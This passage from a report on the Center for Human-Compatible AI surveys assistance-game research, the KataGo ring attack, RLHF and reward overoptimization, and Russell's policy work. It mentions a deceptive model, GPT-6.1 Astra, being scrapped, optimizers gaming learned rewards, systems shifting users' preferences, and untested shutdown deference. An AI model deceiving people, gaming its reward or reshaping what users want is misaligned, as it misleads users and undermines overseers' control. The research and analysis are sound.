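| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Finally, 16 people each built one house five times. The first time was for practice. They then built it alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in varying order. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If it built something wrong and the person broke one or two of the blocks, it would remove other incorrect blocks itself.

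This is the best evidence so far that assistance games can work at scale with real people. But the imitating assistant was a weak baseline, because it learned from only about nine recorded sessions of expert help. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with full RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), because people find it hard to judge a single move, such as a step to the left, on its own.

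The game also leaves out the hardest problem from the earlier theory, which is what the assistant does when its model of the person's goal lacks something important. Any possible house is a pattern of blocks, so the assistant can always represent her true goal. The study did not test whether the assistant would let someone switch it off.

### What an efficient algorithm can guarantee

AssistanceZero is not guaranteed to find a good solution. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, published the first efficient learning algorithms with such a guarantee in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026). They study a simpler game that repeats many times. In each round, the person takes one action and the assistant responds. The person and the assistant start without a common language, so they have to learn what her actions mean.

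The benchmark is the fixed pair of policies that would have earned the most total reward over all the rounds. Trying every pair is impractical, since 10 possible preferences and 10 actions for each player already give 10^20 pairs. The new algorithms run in a reasonable time and guarantee 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the benchmark's total reward, minus a shortfall whose average per round shrinks toward zero as play continues. That average shrinks faster if the two players agree beforehand on a code that lets the person signal a change of plan.

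The algorithms rely on diminishing returns. If a person has three buttons and the assistant has a hundred possible responses, they need to choose which three to attach to the buttons. The first useful response may satisfy many of the person's possible wishes, while each later one adds less because some of the wishes it would satisfy are already covered. Mathematicians call this property submodularity, and good approximation methods exist for problems that have it.

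The same example shows why efficient algorithms probably can't guarantee more. Choosing the three best responses is a case of maximum coverage, the problem of picking a fixed number of sets that together contain as many items as possible. Computer scientists have known since 1998 that guaranteeing more than 63% of the best coverage is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues used this to prove that no efficient algorithm for their game can guarantee more than 63% unless RP = NP. If RP did equal NP, randomized programs could quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which few computer scientists expect.

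An assistant may do much better than this worst-case limit in games with more helpful structure, which building houses in Minecraft seems to have. The guarantee also holds only if both the person and the assistant follow an algorithm. The person has to track past preferences and keep recomputing a joint plan, which real users won't do. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues ran no experiments with people, and they left open the case where the assistant has private information.

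### Attempts with language models

Neither AssistanceZero nor the new algorithms involve a general-purpose language model. Laidlaw and colleagues only sketched how such a model could learn through an assistance game. In their sketch, the messages in a conversation would be the actions, one language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. Two other groups have since applied the framework to existing language models without retraining them.

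*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for inferring what a user wants when the possible goals can't all be listed in advance. Someone may ask for cake ingredients, then specify a vanilla cake for 12, and later rule out dairy. A language model keeps a list of possible goals written in ordinary language. As the conversation develops, it adds goals, removes unlikely ones and compares the rest in pairs to estimate which are most probable. In tests on grocery shopping, household robotics and coding, the assistant using this method matched users' intentions better than assistants that didn't track goals explicitly. Ma and colleagues don't claim that the method is optimal or that its estimates converge on the truth.

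*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) examines when an assistant should ask a question. Suppose the assistant assigns a 60% probability to one meaning of a request and 40% to another. A correct result is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, so acting at once is worth 0.6 on average. If having to answer a question lowers the value to the user by 0.1, asking first is worth 0.9, and the assistant should ask. But if the user can correct a mistake afterward, and doing so also lowers the value by 0.1, acting first is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, and the assistant should act first.

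Their method, REVOIR, has a language model estimate these quantities by imagining possible intentions and the user's likely replies. In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users to learn from. A model that other researchers had trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also scored about 6 points higher than an assistant that always asked. On ambiguous factual questions, ordinary reasoning models asked for fewer clarifications when they had more time to think, and their answers did not reliably improve.

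These results support the claim that an assistant is more helpful if it tracks its uncertainty about what a user wants. But the users in REVOIR's tests were language models, and the method looks only one question ahead. It also wraps around an existing model without changing the model's training. The tests therefore provide little evidence about whether training a language model through an assistance game would make it defer to people, particularly when it could gain by not deferring.

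### When there is more than one person

A machine that serves several people has to trade off their interests, which gives each of them a reason to mislead it. Suppose two housemates share a thermostat that learns from the settings they choose and averages them. One wants 20 degrees and the other wants 24, so if both choose honestly, the average is 22. If the second housemate pretends to want 28, the average becomes 24, which is what he wants. The first can respond by asking for 16.

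Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, showed that there is no general way around this. They adapted a theorem that Allan Gibbard proved about voting in 1973. If people care much more about what the machine will do later than about what happens while they are teaching it, then any deterministic rule that gives everyone a best strategy regardless of what the others do must either allow just two possible outcomes or let one person decide. In a simulated grid world, they also found a case where a person did better by giving a misleading demonstration to a robot that used inverse reinforcement learning.

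Their partial remedy is to make people bear the consequences of lying. If the second housemate has to sit in a room at 28 degrees every time he pretends to like it, he has less reason to pretend. Fickinger and colleagues studied a setting in which people take turns controlling the robot and live with the results, and found that this reduces the incentive to mislead. Their analysis assumes that each person's rewards add up to the same total. This assumption fixes how to compare one person's gain with another's loss, which philosophers and economists have long disputed.

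### When preferences change

The basic assistance game also assumes the person's preferences stay fixed. The 2026 algorithms allow them to change from round to round, but only if the changes don't depend on what the players do. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved this condition is necessary. If preferences can react to earlier play in the worst possible way, any pair of learners in some games with three preferences and only two signals falls short of the benchmark by at least a sixth of a point per round, however long they play.

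Real preferences are unlikely to change in the most damaging way possible, but machines can influence them. For example, a social media feed can make its readers easier to predict. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell, 2024) shows that methods which assume fixed preferences can reward a machine for changing what people want.

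The difficulty is deciding whether to judge a change in someone's preferences by their earlier preferences or their later ones. If a feed turns a reader who dislikes celebrity gossip into one who loves it, the reader ends up satisfied with a change they would have objected to beforehand. Always following the earlier preferences would rule out changes that people welcome, such as learning to enjoy classical music. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of serving someone whose preferences change. Each either allowed influence that people wouldn't want or made the machine too cautious to be useful.

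Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to aligning AI with preferences at all. They argue that a ranking of outcomes leaves out the reasons behind it, and that some values can't be measured on a single scale. A person choosing between a career abroad and caring for her parents may neither prefer one option nor be indifferent between them. They propose that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its social role, much as a doctor or lawyer does, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards.

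Russell had answered part of this five years earlier in *Human Compatible*. He uses "preferences" to cover everything a person might care about, including other people's welfare and the distant future. He wants machines to predict what each person would prefer, not to have values of their own. This deals with the complaint that preferences are too narrow or selfish a target. It doesn't help with the woman who can't rank her two options, because an assistance game needs a reward function that gives each one a number.

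## What has the center changed in AI research and practice?

CHAI's effect on the field is most visible in where its researchers now work and least visible in commercial AI, where companies train language models with a method developed mostly outside the center.

### Where its researchers went

CHAI lists these posts for some of its best-known former doctoral students, a few of whom started at Berkeley before the center opened:

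| Researcher | Doctoral study | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | 2013–2020 | Professor, MIT |
| Jaime Fernández Fisac | 2013–2018 | Professor, Princeton |
| Rohin Shah | 2014–2020 | AGI safety team, Google DeepMind |
| Michael Dennis | 2016–2023 | Researcher, Google DeepMind |
| Adam Gleave | 2017–2023 | Founder, FAR.AI (a safety research nonprofit) |
| Smitha Milli | 2017–2022 | Research scientist, Meta |
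| Dan Hendrycks | 2018–2022 | Director, Center for AI Safety |
| Sam Toyer | 2018–2024 | Model safety team, OpenAI |
| Lawrence Chan | – | METR (a nonprofit that evaluates AI models) |

The list is undated, and some of its entries are out of date. It places Alex Turner, a research fellow in 2022 and 2023, at Google DeepMind, but he had left by September 2026, according to International Business Times' *AI Companies Are Warning About Frontier Development* (2026). It describes Anca Dragan, one of the founding investigators, only as a Berkeley professor, but she became head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind in 2024. Forrester's *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference* names her as a DeepMind speaker at a meeting in February 2025.

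Only some of these people, including Fisac, still work on the center's main proposal. As a student he modeled a person who tries to teach and a robot that expects to be taught, and his 2026 result about building a square from blocks develops the same idea. Dennis instead went on to help build Genie, a DeepMind system that generates playable worlds, which can be used to make agents more capable as well as safer. Hendrycks is best known for benchmarks and for organizing a 2023 statement on extinction risk that Russell signed. His doctoral advisers, Dawn Song and Jacob Steinhardt, were not among the center's founders, so CHAI deserves only part of the credit for his career.

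A full year's graduates are a fairer sample than a list of famous alumni, though a tiny one. According to Russell's 2023 progress report, four students finished between May 2022 and April 2023. Gleave went to FAR.AI, Dennis to DeepMind, Andrea Bajcsy to a professorship at Carnegie Mellon and Paria Rashidinejad to a postdoctoral post at Berkeley.

It is harder to know what they would have done without the center. Shah began his doctorate in program synthesis and moved to CHAI in his fourth year because he had already become convinced that AI safety mattered. The center gave him somewhere to do that work, which is much of what Open Philanthropy had hoped to pay for.

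### The textbook and the annual workshop

The fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (2020) redefined the field's task. Earlier editions had taught the standard model, in which the machine knows a fixed objective. Russell and Norvig drop that assumption in the new preface, so the machine has to learn what to maximize and behave well while it is still unsure. They also added material on deference to people and on assistance games.

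Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, probably introduces more people to the center's ideas than anything else does, but nobody has measured how much readers learn about them. Counts of universities that use the book don't show which chapters instructors assign. Most of the algorithms in the book still start from a given goal or reward function, because the field's existing algorithms do.

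The annual workshop has grown broader than Russell's program. CHAI invited posters on 15 topics for the tenth workshop, in June 2026. One topic combined assistance games with human-AI collaboration. Others included guardrails for language models, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a trained network), formal verification, and structured safety cases (documented arguments that a system is safe enough to use). Participants may repeat what they hear but not who said it, so there is little public record of what the meetings have led to.

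Much of the center's research has also had little to do with assistance games. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, including Russell and Gleave, worked out which reward functions cannot be distinguished using various kinds of evidence. This ambiguity is harmless as long as all the remaining candidates lead to the same behavior, but it becomes dangerous in a new situation where they lead to different behavior.

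In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared the posts that Twitter's ranking algorithm chose with those the same users would have seen in chronological order. The algorithm's choices contained more anger and more hostility toward political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts it picked. Russell's argument about social media had lacked measurements like these, but they cover only one platform and readers' immediate reactions, so they don't settle whether ranking causes lasting polarization.

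### Breaking superhuman Go programs

The center's most striking experimental result concerns the board game Go. Gleave and other CHAI researchers had shown in simulated robot contests that an opponent could make a trained program fail through behavior that looked almost random. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues from MIT, FAR.AI and Berkeley tried the idea on KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program.

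The researchers trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could use KataGo's network to predict its replies, and it was rewarded only for beating KataGo, so it didn't have to become good at Go. The first version, in 2022, exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game before KataGo had cleared away the attacker's remaining stones. Human amateurs beat this attacker easily. Some Go players objected that it won on a technicality, since people would have scored those games for KataGo.

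That objection does not apply to the second attack. In Go, a group of stones is captured when the opponent fills every empty point next to it. The attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo does not defend the ring until it is too late to save it, and loses a large part of the board.

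This attack won more than 97% of games when KataGo searched deeply enough to be superhuman. Deeper search helped, but the attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. People could also learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions from the attack, and it learned to resist the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested that defense and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), each time training a new attacker:

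| Defense | Games won by the new attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on positions from the attack | 91% |
| Alternately training attackers and defenders | 81% |
| Replacing the network with a different type, a vision transformer | 78% |

Most of the attacks that worked reliably were still variations on the ring.

These results support Russell's claim that a long record of success doesn't show a system is sound, but not his criticism of fixed objectives. The goal of winning fully and correctly captures what Go players want, but KataGo still failed because it misjudged the board. Uncertainty about its goal would not have helped. The experiments show the need for guarantees, but no one has built a superhuman Go program with a proof that it is free of such weaknesses.

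### How RLHF differs from assistance

Companies turn raw language models into usable assistants largely through RLHF and methods derived from it. People compare pairs of outputs, and a reward model learns to give each output a score r that fits their choices. In the usual formula, the chance that a person prefers output A to output B is

exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. The developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring outputs, usually with a penalty for straying from its original behavior.

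The founding paper on RLHF came from OpenAI and DeepMind, though the method can look like a product of CHAI because it infers a reward from people. In that paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and four co-authors taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons. Patel (2026), introducing his interview *Paul Christiano*, credits Christiano with inventing RLHF, which is a little too generous because other researchers had published ways of learning from comparisons several years earlier.

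CHAI's connection to the method is indirect. Pieter Abbeel, a founding investigator, worked at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017 but was not an author. Christiano and colleagues also drew on inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Russell had set out in a 2000 paper, 16 years before the center was founded.

The center compared reward learning with assistance in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), by Shah, Freire and colleagues, including Chan, Dennis, Dragan and Russell. In reward learning, one process estimates the reward function and another acts on the estimate. An assistant uses a single policy for both, so it can choose actions based on what it expects to learn later.

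Their examples are set in a kitchen. Suppose a robot doesn't know whether someone wants apple or cherry pie, and she is out for 30 minutes. The dough takes 30 minutes to make and everything else takes 40 (these times are invented). A robot that must finish learning before it acts waits for her to return and serves the pie after 100 minutes. A robot that acts as an assistant makes the dough at once, since either pie needs it, asks about the filling when she returns, and serves the pie after 70 minutes.

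An assistant can also postpone a question until it needs the answer. If some apples may have worms, it asks what to do with a wormy apple only if it finds one. And it can learn from what the user does in the kitchen, without a separate feedback stage.

Shah and colleagues proved that reward learning with questions is equivalent to a restricted assistance game, in which the person and robot can only communicate at first, and then the robot acts alone. Assistance is therefore the more general approach, but it is much harder to compute. A separate reward model also has the practical advantage that developers can test it before they train anything on it.

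The contrast with commercial practice is less sharp than in theory. Developers can collect new comparisons and retrain, and a chatbot can ask questions if its raters preferred that. But while developers optimize the language model, the learned score is its fixed objective, as in the standard model.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens when a language model is optimized against a learned reward model, using a larger reward model as a stand-in for human judgment. As they optimized harder, the smaller reward model's score kept rising, while the larger one's rose and then fell. Russell's argument about optimizers predicts this pattern, although the measurement came from OpenAI.

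OpenAI's stated aims somewhat resemble Russell's principles. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), the company makes faithfulness to human intent the basis of its models' intended behavior. It treats a user's request as usually the best evidence of what that user values, much as Russell's third principle treats behavior as evidence. But the Model Spec describes desired conduct, with limits that OpenAI sets, and doesn't require a model to keep probabilities over reward functions or calculate when to defer. Any company building a helpful product might arrive at similar language, so the resemblance is poor evidence of CHAI's influence.

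### The challenge from language models

One could argue that language models have bypassed the program. In 2016 Russell hoped that machines would learn human values from text. Models trained on text have since done much of this, and their developers didn't have to solve an assistance game. A current model can explain, for example, why nobody should clean a bath with a white dress.

Some safety researchers are fairly satisfied with the results so far. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, called most current language models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), but he remained very worried about future models. International Business Times reported that by September 2026 he put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10%.

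CHAI's side replies that a model can know what people want and still not act on it. When OpenAI scrapped the deceptive GPT-6.1 Astra, Russell told The Information, "I think it's about time". In the same interview, according to InternetUA, he rejected the idea that developers can align a system once and then leave it to run by itself.

Failures like Astra's show that present methods are inadequate. They are weaker evidence for Russell's alternative, which can also fail when the machine's model of people is wrong. A fair test would be to train two copies of a language model, one by RLHF and one through an assistance game, and compare them on tasks where each could gain by ignoring people. No such test appears to have been published.

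Russell doubts that the current approach will lead to human-level AI. On the *AI Futures* podcast in February 2026, he argued that the field was several major breakthroughs away and that scaling had hidden its limits. Yet in a December 2025 interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, he said the threat felt "quite a lot closer" than it had four years before. The two views are compatible if the breakthroughs could come soon, or if less general systems could also escape control. But they leave it unclear how much time he thinks there is to develop a replacement for the current approach.

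### Russell's work on policy

In the year to May 2023, Russell attended a meeting at 10 Downing Street, met the staff of several US senators and had repeated calls with European legislators. These contacts show that he had access to policymakers, but their effect is harder to establish. His progress report makes two specific claims about results, and neither has held up well.

The first is that Russell was instrumental in getting recommender systems, such as those behind social media feeds, classed as high-risk in the EU's AI Act. The European Parliament did add the systems of the largest social media platforms to its draft in 2023, but negotiators dropped them from the final law.

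The other claim concerns a US Supreme Court case about whether platforms are liable for what they recommend. Jonathan Stray, a senior scientist at CHAI, co-wrote a brief arguing that liability should depend on whether a platform contributed to harm, whatever type of algorithm it used. The brief came up in oral argument, and Russell's report presents the outcome as agreement with CHAI's position. But the Court resolved the case on other grounds and declined to rule on how the law protecting platforms applies to recommendations.

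Russell now does much of this work through the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a nonprofit founded in 2024. He is its president, and CHAI's executive director, Mark Nitzberg, is its interim executive director, according to Surf Wiki's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI*. The association held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, just before an international summit there. Russell told the audience that humanity was about to board an airplane that must stay in the air forever, with no safety standards.

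A second conference, at UNESCO's Paris headquarters in February 2026, drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*. Russell said there that AI systems' behavior and test results were producing "flashing warning signals" that should move policymakers to act, according to The Star's *AI triggering 'flashing warning signals', researcher says* (2026). That is a large audience for a young organization, but attendance doesn't show whether any government changed course.

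He has also pressed for agreements between countries. In July 2025 in Shanghai, he joined Chinese and Western scientists in calling for cooperation to keep advanced AI under control, according to International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*. At a summit in New Delhi the following February, he argued that governments must coordinate because the harms cross borders, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). He also told the news agency AFP there that company leaders were in an "arms race" that could, at worst, end in human extinction, Fortune (2026) reported.

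Russell's preferred remedy has become more specific. In 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for at least six months. In the October 2026 interview, according to InternetUA, he criticized a proposal from Anthropic's leaders to slow AI development. He wanted governments to certify each model before it goes on the market, as they do with passenger aircraft. Certification would keep a system off the market until its developer had shown that it was safe, whereas a slowdown could end before anyone had shown this.

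Certification would need a standard of evidence that doesn't yet exist for AI. Aviation regulators can draw on decades of engineering knowledge about how aircraft fail. The Go program KataGo would have passed any test based on its record against human players, but the ring attack would still have beaten it.
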